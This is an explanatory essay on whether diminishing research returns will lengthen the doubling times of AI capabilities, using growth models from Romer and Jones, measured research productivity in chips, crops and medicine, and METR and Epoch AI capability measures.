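# Diminishing research returns and the doubling time of AI capabilities

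## The argument and the quantities it uses

Research has diminishing returns when each further improvement to a technology takes more research than the one before. Bloom, Jones, Van Reenen and Webb made the best-known case for this in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020). In the fields they studied, from farming to semiconductors, steady progress took a growing research effort.

*Making AI Inevitable* (2025) uses that finding to argue against forecasts of very fast AI progress. The measured abilities of AI systems have grown roughly exponentially for years, which means each doubling has taken about as long as the last. Over the same years, the companies building these systems have multiplied their staff and computing power. If the doublings depended on that expansion, they should take longer once the expansion slows. A slowdown would matter a great deal, because an ability that doubles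 every four months grows 512-fold in three years, while one that doubles every year grows eightfold.

### The argument in four steps

1. Each further improvement in AI takes more research than the last.
2. AI has improved at a steady exponential rate all the same, because research effort has itself grown exponentially.
3. Effort cannot go on multiplying at that pace.
4. Progress will therefore slow, and doubling times will lengthen.

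People who disagree about most of the rest of the argument agree that successive improvements take more and more research effort. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), which takes seriously the prospect of a century of technological progress in a decade, attributes this to people finding the easy ideas first. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) names two easy gains that AI developers have already made and cannot repeat. They removed duplicated text from the web pages on which they train models, and they corrected the balance between the size of a model and the amount of data it trains on.

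There is little doubt about the growth in effort either. Tadepalli estimates that staff numbers at the leading laboratories have grown roughly 2.3- to 2.4-fold a year since OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that the world's AI computing capacity grows about 3.3-fold a year. The fact that capabilities and effort have risen together does not prove that the capabilities curve would have flattened without the growth in effort, so the causal claim needs a model of growth and evidence from fields with a longer record.

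Research effort cannot keep growing this fast indefinitely. A laboratory of 1,000 people that grew 2.3-fold every year would employ about four million after ten years. Money and electricity also limit growth in chips, probably sooner. A speaker on a podcast from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, estimated that compute was growing about five-fold a year and expected that growth to slow within about two years.

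But if AI systems can do research themselves, research effort can keep multiplying after hiring has stopped. Most of the disagreement about the argument is about how far this will go. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) accepts that AI research probably gets harder, but says this may slow progress only slightly, because automation might raise research output by much more than the added difficulty lowers it. The paper says it is unclear whether the slowdown has already begun.

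Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, derived a strict version of the conclusion. In their model, if computing power grows at half its former rate, the length of task that AI systems can complete also grows at half its former rate. Using OpenAI's projections of its spending on compute, the model projects that systems able to succeed at month-long tasks half the time will arrive in 2033 instead of 2029. The result depends on their stated assumption that computing power for experiments, not human or AI labour, limits the search for better algorithms. This assumption excludes the case in which AI systems doing research keep progress going by themselves.

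### Growth rates and doubling times

Growth this fast is easiest to handle in logarithmic units. The growth rate, *g*, is the natural logarithm of the factor by which a quantity multiplies in a year, so a quantity that triples has *g* = ln 3, about 1.10. The doubling time is the time that the quantity takes to double at its current growth rate:

doubling time = ln 2 / *g*

For yearly tripling this gives 0.693 / 1.10 = 0.63 years, or 7.6 months. Other values follow in the same way.

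| Growth factor per year | Growth rate *g* | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.69 | 12 months |
| 3 | 1.10 | 7.6 months |
| 3.3 | 1.19 | 7 months |
| 5 | 1.61 | 5.2 months |
| 8 | 2.08 | 4 months |
| 10 | 2.30 | 3.6 months |

Growth is exponential when the growth rate *g* is constant, which also makes the doubling time constant. A common mistake is to treat a fall in the yearly growth factor as an equal fall in the growth rate, which is the factor's logarithm. If a quantity that used to grow nine-fold a year now grows three-fold, its yearly factor has fallen by two thirds, but its growth rate has only halved, since ln 9 is twice ln 3. Its doubling time has risen from 3.8 months to 7.6, but it is still growing very fast. A quantity can still make large gains every year while its doubling time lengthens.

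### Effort, efficiency and effective compute

Research effort, *R*, covers everything used to find improvements: researchers, computing power for their experiments, and AI systems that work as researchers. Cunningham and colleagues calculate its growth rate by averaging the growth rates of these inputs, weighted by each one's share of spending. Suppose a laboratory spends half its research budget on staff, whose number doubles every year (*g* = 0.69), and half on computing power for experiments, which quadruples every year (*g* = 1.39). Its research effort then grows at a rate of 1.04, or about 2.8-fold a year.

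Algorithmic efficiency, *A*, is the inverse of the computing power that a developer needs to reach a fixed level of performance. If better methods can match last year's performance with a third of the compute, *A* has tripled. Cunningham and colleagues use the performance of GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, as the fixed level. They estimate that algorithmic progress cut the training compute needed to match GPT-2's error in predicting text by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. Spread evenly over seven years, that is a continuous growth rate of 0.94 per year and a doubling time of just under nine months.

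Effective compute is physical training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. A developer with four times the compute and methods three times as efficient has twelve times the effective compute. Because the two factors multiply, their growth rates add (ln 4 + ln 3 = ln 12). If both gains recur every year, effective compute doubles every 3.3 months. If either factor grows more slowly, the doubling time lengthens unless the other grows fast enough to compensate.

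### Steady progress with falling research productivity

Research productivity is the growth rate of a technology divided by the research effort spent on it. It can fall sharply even when a field seems to be doing well. If effort and efficiency both triple every year, the round numbers Cunningham and colleagues adopt for AI, the growth rate stays constant while effort triples, so research productivity falls by two-thirds each year.

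| Year | Research effort | Efficiency | Growth rate of efficiency | Research productivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| 1 | 3 | 3 | 1.10 | 0.37 |
| 2 | 9 | 9 | 1.10 | 0.12 |
| 3 | 27 | 27 | 1.10 | 0.04 |

The efficiency curve is a perfect exponential, so it doesn't show that the proportional gain per researcher falls by two thirds a year. By year three, it takes 27 researchers to achieve the yearly tripling that one achieved at the start.

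Efficiency gains are counted in percentages here because capability seems to respond to percentage gains. Cunningham and colleagues note that scores have risen by about the same number of points each time training compute is multiplied by a given factor, across many orders of magnitude. In absolute units, returns in the example don't diminish, since 27 times the effort brings 27 times the increase and each researcher adds as much efficiency as ever. But a fixed absolute increase raises capability by less as efficiency grows.

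The example also shows how progress would slow. Each doubling of efficiency requires twice as many researcher-years as the one before. If progress depends only on researcher-years, a constant workforce of 27 researchers takes twice as long to achieve each successive doubling. The growth equation generalises this to other rates of depletion.

### Two measures of capability

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, measures capability by the length of the tasks a system can complete. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. For most tasks, skilled professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity make timed attempts. AI systems then attempt the same tasks, and METR fits a curve for each system that relates its chance of success to the human time. The time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses a chosen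 success rate, usually 50%.

GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on around a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The horizon thus measures the difficulty of tasks, not how long a system can work unattended. Unlike most paid work, the tasks come with all the instructions and have a result that a program can check. METR also considered horizons above 16 hours unreliable when measured with the tasks it had up to the summer of 2026. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR has since added far longer tasks.

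The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from Epoch AI, combines results from many benchmarks, or standard tests, into a single score per model. Any one benchmark can mislead. No model can score above 100% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, so yearly gains must shrink as models approach that limit, whatever is happening to research. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) cites shrinking MMLU gains as evidence of diminishing returns. It reports that yearly gains fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025, while research spending rose from $52 billion to a projected $250 billion.

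Cunningham and colleagues estimate that an ECI score rises by about 6.5 points each time training compute grows by a factor of *e* (2.72), or 4.5 points per doubling. A constant doubling time in effective compute therefore corresponds to a steady number of ECI points a year, and doubling the score itself has no useful meaning. For example, Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, another model from the AI company Anthropic. That gap corresponds to roughly a twelve-fold increase in effective compute, if better algorithms and more chips count alike.

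### Three courses for the doubling time

Doubling times can lengthen, stay constant or shorten from here. The example below starts with a system whose time horizon today is one eight-hour working day and at first doubles every four months. Four months is the fast end of the four-to-seven-month range that Tadepalli draws from METR's data. The yearly doubling times are invented for illustration, and the horizons are in working days.

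| Course | Doubling time in years 1, 2 and 3 | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lengthening | 4, 6, 12 months | 8 days | 32 days | 64 days |
| Constant | 4, 4, 4 months | 8 days | 64 days | 512 days |
| Shortening | 4, 3, 2 months | 8 days | 128 days | 8,192 days |

The three scenarios look identical for a year. By the end of the third year, the system would have even odds of completing a project that takes a skilled person about three months if doubling times lengthen, two years if they stay constant, and about 33 years if they shorten. Even three months is a large increase from the starting point of one day. No one could time a human on a 33-year task, so the measure would have stopped being useful well before then.

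We cannot tell from an observed trend alone what would happen if the inputs stopped growing. Cunningham and colleagues ask how the growth rate would change if human researchers and physical compute were held fixed. They use the term "self-sustaining acceleration" only for growth that would speed up even then. Doubling times can stay constant even if progress would slow as soon as developers stopped hiring and buying chips. A burst of investment can also shorten doubling times for a while without any feedback from AI into research.

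Whitfill and colleagues expect doubling times to lengthen if compute growth slows, and *METR Time Horizons* predicts a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027. METR fits a constant doubling time to its measurements because it has seen no evidence of a slowdown. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, and Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, argue that doubling times are already shortening. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up its own development.) Both start from METR's estimate that Anthropic now improves its models about twice as fast as it did before.

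## Why steady growth needs growing research effort

The forecast of longer doubling times assumes that steady progress requires growing research effort. If constant effort could produce the same percentage gains forever, a laboratory could stop hiring and its technology would keep doubling at the same rate. In the early 1990s, many economists adopted a model of innovation in which constant effort does produce constant percentage gains.

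### Romer's model and Jones's objection

*Endogenous Technological Change* (Romer, 1990) explains economic growth as the result of firms paying people to invent things. In the model, the level of technology, *A*, is the number of existing designs for goods, and each researcher's yearly output of new designs is proportional to *A*. Romer argues that an engineer working today produces more than one who had the same amount of training a century ago, because she can use everything that others have worked out since. All researchers can use every existing design at once, since one person's use of a design doesn't stop anyone else from using it.

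With *R* for research effort and θ for a constant that sets how productive research is, the number of new designs per year is

dA/dt = θ · R · A

Dividing both sides by *A* gives the growth rate, g_A = θ · R. If a thousand researchers improve the technology by 2% this year, they will improve it by 2% every year, and two thousand would improve it by 4%. So a constant number of researchers is enough for steady growth, and adding more permanently raises the growth rate.

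Romer acknowledged that unbounded growth is "more like an assumption than a result of the model". If researchers' productivity rose less than in proportion to *A*, people would move from research into manufacturing, and growth would slow. He thought that theory could not settle whether research opportunities were running out, and he made productivity proportional to *A* because he saw no evidence in recent history that they were.

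*Time Series Tests of Endogenous Growth Models* (Jones, 1995) compared the number of researchers with productivity growth. The United States had fewer than 200,000 scientists and engineers in research and development in 1950 and almost a million by the late 1980s. Japan went from about 120,000 in 1965 to over 400,000 in 1987. If productivity growth were proportional to the number of researchers, as in Romer's equation, American productivity growth should have risen about five-fold. Instead it showed no clear trend, and in France and Japan productivity growth fell. Jones used total factor productivity, the part of output that the quantities of labour and capital don't explain.

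American incomes had grown at much the same pace for a century. Jones imagines an economist in 1929 who uses the trend in output per person since 1880 to forecast its level in 1987. The forecast would have been only about 5% too high.

A country's growth also depends on ideas from other countries, so national comparisons might mislead. Jones responds that researcher numbers rose steeply in all four countries he examined (the United States, Japan, Germany and France), so their combined total did too. Adding more countries seems unlikely to reverse that.

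A more serious challenge is that these figures don't show *why* extra researchers failed to speed up growth. Young (1995) suggested in *Growth Without Scale Effects* that a larger market supports more kinds of product, such as a wider choice of contraceptives. If every kind needs its own research, the extra researchers spread out over more products and no single product improves any faster, even if ideas aren't getting harder to find. National totals can't distinguish this explanation from ideas getting harder to find, but the record of a single technology can help. If steady progress in one narrow technology also took more and more researchers, the spread of research over new products would not explain it.

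### The growth equation

Jones (1995), in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, modified Romer's model to fit the evidence. The equation below has the form that Jones (2021), in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, uses, with the constant θ added:

dA/dt = θ · R^λ · A^(1−β)

Dividing by *A* again gives the growth rate:

g_A = θ · R^λ / A^β

The exponent λ (lambda) accounts for duplicated research. When ten laboratories test the same idea in the same month, nine of the tests may add very little. With λ = 1, there is no duplication, and doubling the effort doubles the rate of discovery. With λ = 0.5, doubling the effort raises the rate by only 41%, and doubling the rate takes four times the effort.

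The exponent β (beta) represents idea difficulty. Its value depends on which of two opposite effects is stronger, and by how much. Earlier discoveries can make researchers more productive, as in Romer's model. Economists call this standing on shoulders. But researchers may also find the obvious ideas first, an effect called fishing-out. *Growth and Ideas* (Jones, 2004) compares this to a pond stocked with only 100 fish, where each catch makes the next one harder.

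Many papers instead write the exponent on *A* as φ (phi), where β = 1 − φ. The table shows what changes when the technology level doubles and research effort stays the same.

| β | φ | New discoveries per year | Growth rate of the technology |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 times as many | Unchanged |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.41 times as many | 0.71 times as high |
| 1 | 0 | Unchanged | 0.5 times as high |
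| 3 | −2 | 0.25 times as many | 0.125 times as high |

Romer's model has β = 0. At β = 0.5, researchers make more discoveries each year because the standing-on-shoulders effect outweighs the fishing-out effect, but the growth rate still falls. The argument therefore holds even if modern researchers have better tools and know more than their predecessors. To keep the growth rate constant, their productivity would have to rise in full proportion to the technology itself. Jones's rough fit for the American economy is β = 3 with λ = 1. At those values, even the absolute gains shrink.

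The argument about AI holds even if β is lower than that. Steady growth requires growing effort whenever β is above zero, and the size of β affects how quickly progress slows if effort doesn't grow.

### From growth in effort to growth in technology

The link between the two growth rates takes five steps of algebra.

1. Start from the growth rate: g_A = θ · R^λ · A^(−β).
2. Take logarithms: ln g_A = ln θ + λ ln R − β ln A.
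3. See how each side changes over time. The constant θ drops out, and the change in the logarithm of a quantity is its growth rate, so: growth rate of g_A = λ · g_R − β · g_A.
4. In balanced growth, effort and technology both grow at constant rates. As g_A isn't changing, the left-hand side is zero, which leaves β · g_A = λ · g_R.
5. Divide by β: g_A = (λ/β) · g_R = r · g_R.

In balanced growth, each doubling of research effort goes with *r* doublings of the technology, where *r* is the return to research. The technology's doubling time is therefore the doubling time of research effort divided by *r*. If effort doubles every eight months and *r* is 0.5, the technology doubles every 16 months.

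Step 3 also shows why growth tends to settle at this rate. Growing effort raises g_A, while progress lowers it by using up the easier ideas. If g_A is above r · g_R, ideas get harder faster than effort can compensate, so growth slows. If g_A is below that rate, growth speeds up.

The long-run growth rate does not depend on the *amount* of research effort. Technology improves no faster in the long run in a field with a million researchers than in one with a thousand, if *r* and the growth rate of the number of researchers are the same in both. More researchers still make a large difference to how advanced the technology is. Suppose λ and β are both 1, and a laboratory's effort and efficiency are both tripling every year. The laboratory suddenly doubles its effort, then goes back to tripling it every year. The doubling time of efficiency drops at once from 7.6 months to 3.8, then drifts back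 to 7.6. The laboratory ends up with twice the efficiency it would otherwise have had.

Jones concludes that a research subsidy speeds up growth for a while without changing its long-run rate. In *From Balanced Growth to Innovation Cycles* (2026), Le Van, Nguyen-Trong and colleagues reach the same conclusion with a fuller model in which research also uses part of the economy's savings. They show that their economy always converges to balanced growth if returns diminish strongly enough and existing knowledge, on balance, doesn't hinder discovery.

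They also found an exception. In their model, old knowledge becomes obsolete. If the difficulty of finding new ideas rises very quickly, discovery can become too slow to replace the knowledge that has gone out of date. The stock of knowledge then shrinks, discovery gets easier again, and innovation swings between high and low periods. They chose the numbers that produce these swings to stress-test the theory, not to estimate any real economy.

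### Sources of growth in effort

Economists call this theory semi-endogenous growth. Research produces the growth, but the long-run rate depends on something outside the model, usually population growth in the case of a whole economy. The number of researchers can grow faster than the population only while a rising share of people do research, and that share can't exceed 100%. If research effort eventually grew by 1% a year and *r* were 1, the technology would double about every 70 years.

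Economies can grow faster than their long-run rate for a long time. Jones attributes only about 20% of American growth since 1950 to population growth, and the rest to more education, better use of people's talents, and a rising share of people in research around the world. None of these gains can continue forever. AI laboratories have more than doubled their staff each year, and that growth is also temporary.

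Better researchers are not an easy substitute for more of them. Suppose each year of education makes a researcher 5% more productive. Twenty years of it makes her about 2.7 times as productive as someone with none, but the next generation, with the same twenty years, does no better. Jones points out that lasting growth in quality would require people to learn faster in proportion to how much their parents knew, and he finds essentially no evidence for this. (The obvious exception would be AI systems that do research and keep improving.)

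Equipment can grow faster than the population because a richer economy can buy more of it. Besiroglu, Emery-Xu and Thompson (2022), in *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D*, added research capital, such as computers, to the equation. Write λ_L for the exponent on research staff, λ_K for the exponent on research capital, and *n* for population growth. In their balanced growth, capital keeps pace with total output, which grows at g_A + n. Step 4 of the derivation then becomes

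β · g_A = λ_K · (g_A + n) + λ_L · n

and solving for g_A gives

g_A = (λ_K + λ_L) · n / (β − λ_K)

The technology now helps to fund its own research, so λ_K appears in the denominator as well. Besiroglu and colleagues use λ_L = 0.4 and β = 0.5 in one of their illustrations. With these values, the technology grows at 0.8 times the rate of population growth if capital has no role in research, 1.25 times that rate if λ_K = 0.1, and twice that rate if λ_K = 0.2. A field that relies heavily on computers can therefore sustain faster growth than its supply of people alone would allow, but its growth still slows if the money for computers stops growing.

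### Reading the return to research from past growth

Rearranging the balanced-growth result also gives an estimate of the return to research, *r* = g_A / g_R. This requires only the growth rates of a technology and of the research effort behind it. If algorithmic efficiency and research effort both triple every year, *r* is 1.

Dividing the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of research effort gives *r* only if both growth rates have settled down. Suppose the true *r* is 1 and the growth rate of effort suddenly halves. Efficiency keeps growing at nearly its old rate for a while, so the ratio starts at 2. If the growth rate of effort suddenly doubles instead, the ratio starts at 0.5. An estimate made during an investment boom can therefore understate the return to research, and one made just after the boom can overstate it.

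Even perfect data from a period of balanced growth isn't enough to estimate λ and β separately. A field with λ = β = 1 and a field with λ = β = 0.5 both have *r* = 1, so their past growth looks the same, but their growth differs once research effort stops growing.

### How fast doubling times lengthen

Cunningham and colleagues apply the growth equation to AI, with algorithmic efficiency as the technology. The examples here assume, for illustration, that effort and efficiency have both been tripling every year and that λ = β = 1. Efficiency therefore doubles every 7.6 months at the start.

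Suppose research effort stops growing. The laboratories keep their researchers and computers but add no more, and AI systems contribute no more to research than they already do. With *R* fixed and β = 1, efficiency rises by the same absolute amount each year, which is 1.10 times its starting level because the growth rate at the start was 1.10. Efficiency is 2.10 times its starting level after one year and 3.20 times after two.

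The growth rate is the yearly gain divided by the current level of efficiency. After one year it is 1.10 / 2.10 = 0.52, so the doubling time is 0.693 / 0.52 = 1.32 years, or 15.9 months. After two years it is 24.2 months. (As growth keeps slowing, the next doubling always takes longer than the current doubling time.)

Now suppose that effort keeps growing, but at half its former rate. Because growth rates are logarithms, this means multiplying by 1.73 each year instead of 3. By the balanced-growth result with *r* = 1, efficiency eventually grows at half its former rate too, so its doubling time doubles to 15.1 months.

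The doubling time approaches its final value gradually. Just after the growth rate of effort changes, the number of researchers and the stock of untried ideas are the same as the day before, so efficiency is still growing at its old rate. The gap between the current doubling time and its final value then halves every ln 2 / (λ · g_R) years, where g_R is the new growth rate of effort. Here that is 0.693 / 0.549 = 1.26 years, or about 15 months. The table compares the two cases with λ = β = 1.

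| Years after the change | Doubling time if effort stops growing | Doubling time if its growth rate halves | Efficiency if effort stops growing | Efficiency if its growth rate halves | Efficiency with no change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.6 months | 7.6 months | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 15.9 months | 10.8 months | 2.1 | 2.5 | 3 |
| 2 | 24.2 months | 12.6 months | 3.2 | 5.0 | 9 |
| 3 | 32.5 months | 13.7 months | 4.3 | 9.4 | 27 |

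In the halved case, efficiency would be growing 2.5-fold a year one year after the change, instead of three-fold. A difference of that size could easily be mistaken for measurement error. A year of apparently steady doubling times after investment growth falls is therefore weak evidence that investment doesn't matter. The real delay could well be longer, because the equation assumes that effort produces results immediately, while experiments take time to plan, run and put to use.

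### The same return with a slower slowdown

If λ and β are both 0.5 instead of 1, the return to research is still 1, and the doubling time before effort stops growing is still 7.6 months. The doubling time then rises more slowly, to 11.7 months after one year and 15.9 months after two. When λ and β were both 1, it reached 15.9 months after one year. After three years, efficiency is 7.0 times its starting level, compared with 4.3 times when λ and β were both 1.

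The difference comes from how much the growth in effort was contributing. With λ = β = 1, ideas became three times harder to find each year, and tripling the effort exactly offset this. With λ = β = 0.5, ideas became only 1.73 times harder to find each year, but tripling the effort still only just offset this because so much of the extra work was duplication. Since the extra effort was achieving less in the second case, stopping its growth slows progress less.

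The general rule follows from step 3 of the derivation. With *R* fixed, the growth rate of g_A is −β · g_A, so 1/g_A rises by exactly β each year. The doubling time is ln 2 / g_A, so it rises by β · ln 2 years, or 8.3 · β months, for every year that research effort stays constant, regardless of how fast the technology was growing before. The increase is 8.3 months a year for β = 1, 4.2 months for β = 0.5, and 1.7 months for β = 0.2.

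If effort keeps growing at a lower rate, *r* determines the final doubling time, and λ determines how quickly the doubling time gets there. In the example where the growth rate of effort halves, changing λ and β from 1 to 0.5 leaves the final doubling time at 15.1 months, but half the adjustment takes 30 months instead of 15. Two people who agree that *r* is 1 and expect the same investment can therefore make quite different forecasts for the next three years.

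### When the technology feeds its own research

All these cases treat research effort as something that people supply from outside. If AI systems do the research, better algorithms also increase the effort. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* takes the extreme case in which AI systems do all of it on a fixed stock of computers. Research effort is then the amount of compute, *c*, multiplied by how efficiently the systems use it:

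R = c · A

Putting this into the growth equation gives

g_A = θ · c^λ · A^(λ−β)

Growth now slows if λ is smaller than β (*r* below 1) and speeds up if λ is larger (*r* above 1). The doubling time changes by 8.3 · (β − λ) months each year. The examples in the table all have λ = 1 and a starting doubling time of 7.6 months.

| Return to research | Growth with fixed compute | Example | Change in the doubling time |
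|---|---|---|---|
| *r* below 1 | Slows | β = 1.25, *r* = 0.8 | 2.1 months longer each year |
| *r* equal to 1 | Stays exponential | β = 1, *r* = 1 | None |
| *r* above 1 | Accelerates | β = 0.8, *r* = 1.25 | 1.7 months shorter each year |

With *r* = 0.8, ideas still get harder to find faster than the AI researchers improve, so doubling times lengthen, but much more slowly than they would with constant research effort. With *r* = 1.25, the doubling time would reach zero and efficiency would become infinite after about four and a half years. No real technology can do that, so the equation must stop being accurate before then. Cunningham and colleagues also point out that λ and β need not stay constant, so self-sustaining acceleration could begin and later end.

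Small differences in *r* therefore matter a lot near 1, and Epoch AI's estimates for different kinds of software fall on both sides of it. The threshold also depends on the assumption that research needs only thinking. If progress also requires large experiments, and better algorithms don't greatly reduce the resources those experiments need, effort grows more slowly than *A* and an *r* slightly above 1 is not enough for acceleration.

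## Measured research productivity in chips, crops and the wider economy

In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) found that research productivity had fallen in nearly every case they examined, from single technologies, such as computer chips and corn, to firms and the whole American economy. They were testing Young's claim that extra researchers merely spread out over more products. If that were true, constant effort on any one product should keep improving it at a constant rate. The detailed figures here come from the 2017 working paper of the same title.

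### Measuring effort in wages

Bloom and colleagues measure research effort by dividing research spending by the average pay of highly educated workers. The result, which they call the effective number of researchers, is the number the money could have hired if it had all gone on salaries. A headcount would leave out equipment and materials, and would count weak and strong researchers equally.

Clancy gives an example in *Are ideas getting harder to find?*, a review of the dispute for the OECD. In inflation-adjusted dollars, an industry spends $20 million on research in 1950, when a scientist earns $20,000, and $80 million in 2000, when a scientist earns $80,000. The effective number of researchers is 1,000 in both years, but an economist who corrected only for inflation would conclude that effort had quadrupled. Research productivity would then seem to fall in any economy that was getting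 richer, even if Romer's equation held exactly.

Dividing research spending by wages also corrects for ability, as long as firms pay less able researchers less, but the correction is imperfect. As more people go to college, the average graduate may become less able, and graduate pay may then rise more slowly than the wage of a researcher of fixed ability. If so, the method would overstate the growth in research effort. Bloom and colleagues got similar results when they used income per person instead of graduate pay.

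They measure output as the growth rate of the technology and assume no duplication (λ = 1). A lower λ would make the falls in research productivity smaller but wouldn't remove them.

### The transistor calculation

Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Bloom and colleagues treated that rate as constant from 1971 to 2014. They measured research effort by adding up the relevant research spending of 30 semiconductor firms and 11 makers of chip-manufacturing equipment. By this measure, the effective number of researchers rose 18-fold. Since the growth rate equals research productivity times the effective number of researchers, research productivity fell by a factor of 18.

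1. A doubling every two years is a growth rate of 0.693 / 2 = 0.35 per year. Over 43 years this makes 21.5 doublings, or about a three-million-fold increase.
2. An 18-fold rise in effort over 43 years is a growth rate of ln 18 / 43 = 0.067 per year.
3. Density grew no faster in 2014 than in 1971, with 18 times the effort, so research productivity fell 18-fold. It halved every 0.693 / 0.067 = 10.3 years.
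4. With λ = 1, idea difficulty is β = 0.067 / 0.35 = 0.19.
5. The return to research is *r* = 1 / 0.19, or about 5.2. Effort doubled 4.2 times while density doubled 21.5 times.

A β of 0.19 is very low, so the chip industry could have kept making rapid progress for years without adding researchers, despite the 18-fold fall in research productivity. If it had stopped adding them in 2014, the doubling time would have lengthened by 8.3 · β, or about 1.6, months each year, from 24 months to 40 after a decade. Density would have grown 14-fold in those ten years instead of 32-fold, so growing effort still made a large difference.

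The result depends somewhat on which research counts. Semiconductors made up 75% of Intel's patents in 1970, for example, but only 8% in 2010, so much of its later research may have had little to do with transistor density. When Bloom and colleagues weighted each firm's spending by its share of semiconductor patents, research effort rose eight-fold, compared with 26-fold on a broader measure. These figures put β between 0.14 and 0.22. Counting Intel alone gives a 347-fold rise, but Intel did only 0.4% of the industry's research in 1971, so most of that rise comes from the company's own growth.

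Density may also be the wrong output to measure. Clancy cites an argument by Kressel that chip researchers now put much of their effort into other goals, such as energy efficiency. If so, the calculation includes research that was never meant to improve density, and the true β is lower still.

### From corn to the American economy

The other cases had much slower progress and, mostly, much higher values of β. The estimates in the table all assume λ = 1.

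| Technology or output | Period | Rise in research effort | Yearly change in research productivity | β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transistor density | 1971–2014 | 18-fold | −6.8% | 0.2 |
| Corn yields, seed research only | 1969–2009 | 23-fold | −9.9% | 7.2 |
| Corn yields, with crop protection | 1969–2009 | 5.3-fold | −6.2% | 4.5 |
| Soybean yields, seed research only | 1969–2009 | 23-fold | −7.3% | 6.3 |
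| Cotton yields, with crop protection | 1969–2009 | 1.7-fold | +1.3% | −0.9 |
| Sales of listed firms | Three decades | 3.8-fold | −11.1% | 1.1 |
| US productivity | 1930s–2000s | 23-fold | −5.1% | 3.4 |

Research productivity fell at about the same rate in chips and soybeans, but their β values differ because transistor density grew 35% a year while soybean yields grew little more than 1%. A high β means that a small advance used up a lot of the remaining opportunity.

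For cotton, whether research productivity rose or fell depends on which research is counted. Seed research alone grew nearly 11-fold, and productivity measured against it fell by 3.4% a year. If research on herbicides and pesticides is included, effort rose only 1.7-fold and productivity increased. For corn, soybeans and wheat, productivity fell under both definitions.

For medicine, Bloom and colleagues measured output in years of life saved and effort in publications or clinical trials. Each published cancer trial was associated with more than eight years of life saved per 100,000 people in 1985, but just over one by 2006. New drug approvals per unit of research effort also fell. Cancer research productivity had risen substantially between 1975 and the mid-1980s, so a field can become easier for a time before it gets harder. Trials are a rough measure of effort because they differ greatly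 in size.

Among the 469 publicly traded American companies that Bloom and colleagues could follow for three decades, research productivity fell 9.2-fold on average when they measured output by sales growth. It rose at about 12% of the firms. According to Clancy, Boeing and Hünermund found the same general decline among firms in Germany and China. But a firm can increase its sales without new technology by entering a bigger market.

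Across the whole economy, research productivity fell 41-fold between the 1930s and the 2000s. Almost all of this reflects a 23-fold rise in research effort. Slower productivity growth accounts for less than a factor of two. The measure of effort is imprecise here because it includes spending on books, music and films.

Some critics whom Clancy reviews object that progress comes mainly from inventing new kinds of technology. Breeders may find it harder and harder to produce a faster horse, but that stops mattering once someone invents the car. The broader measures capture such inventions, which studies of corn or transistors miss. Antibiotics, chemotherapy and gene therapy all count towards years of life saved, and firms can raise their sales with any technology. Research productivity fell on these measures as well. However, broad measures also reflect much that has nothing to do with research.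 Clancy cites work by Vollrath that attributes part of the American productivity slowdown since 2000 to people spending more on services and moving house less often.

### Percentages or absolute amounts

Bloom and colleagues count an idea as something that improves a technology by a fixed percentage. They concede that a more accurate title for their paper might have been "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" Many critics think the percentage standard decides the result in advance.

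Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* makes the point with chips. After 25 doublings, a chip has over 30 million times as many transistors as at the start, so the next doubling adds another 30 million times the original number. It would be strange to expect this to take no more researchers than the first doubling did. In the calculation above, density rose three-million-fold while effort rose 18-fold, so each researcher in 2014 was adding about 165,000 times as many transistors per chip as a researcher in 1971.

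In *Additive Growth* (2022), Philippon argues that the productivity of whole economies grows by roughly constant amounts, not constant percentages. If that is the normal pattern, a falling growth rate is not evidence that something is wrong with research.

Even if the objection is right, doubling times still lengthen. In Clancy's example, American agricultural research stayed roughly constant between 1980 and 2008, while corn yields rose by about 1.5 bushels per acre every year, from roughly 100 bushels to 150. One side in the dispute sees steady progress from steady effort, while the other sees the growth rate falling from 1.5% to 1.0%. Both descriptions are correct, and in both the doubling time rises from about 46 years to 69. In the growth equation, constant absolute gains from constant effort mean β = 1, whereas steady exponential growth would require β = 0.

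The corn example is also unusual because research effort stopped growing. In most of the other cases effort kept rising, so economists have to infer from the equation what would have happened if it had stopped. Corn is only a rough test, because Clancy's figure covers all agricultural research, while Bloom and colleagues find that the part aimed at corn yields grew several-fold over a similar period.

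Measuring gains in absolute amounts instead of percentages makes chip research look far more productive than before, because β is below 1. But in fields where β is above 1, such as corn, soybeans and wheat, even the absolute gain per researcher fell. For medicine, Bloom and colleagues measured years of life saved rather than a percentage gain, because life expectancy has risen by a fairly constant number of years per decade. Years of life saved still fell relative to the number of trials.

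### Plentiful ideas and weak growth

None of these measures counts ideas directly. If breeders develop better seeds but farmers don't buy them, yields stagnate even though the research succeeded. An essay in the magazine Asterisk uses this example to argue that markets are at fault. It relies mainly on *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues, 2026), which separately measures how many patents firms get from their research and how much growth they get from their patents.

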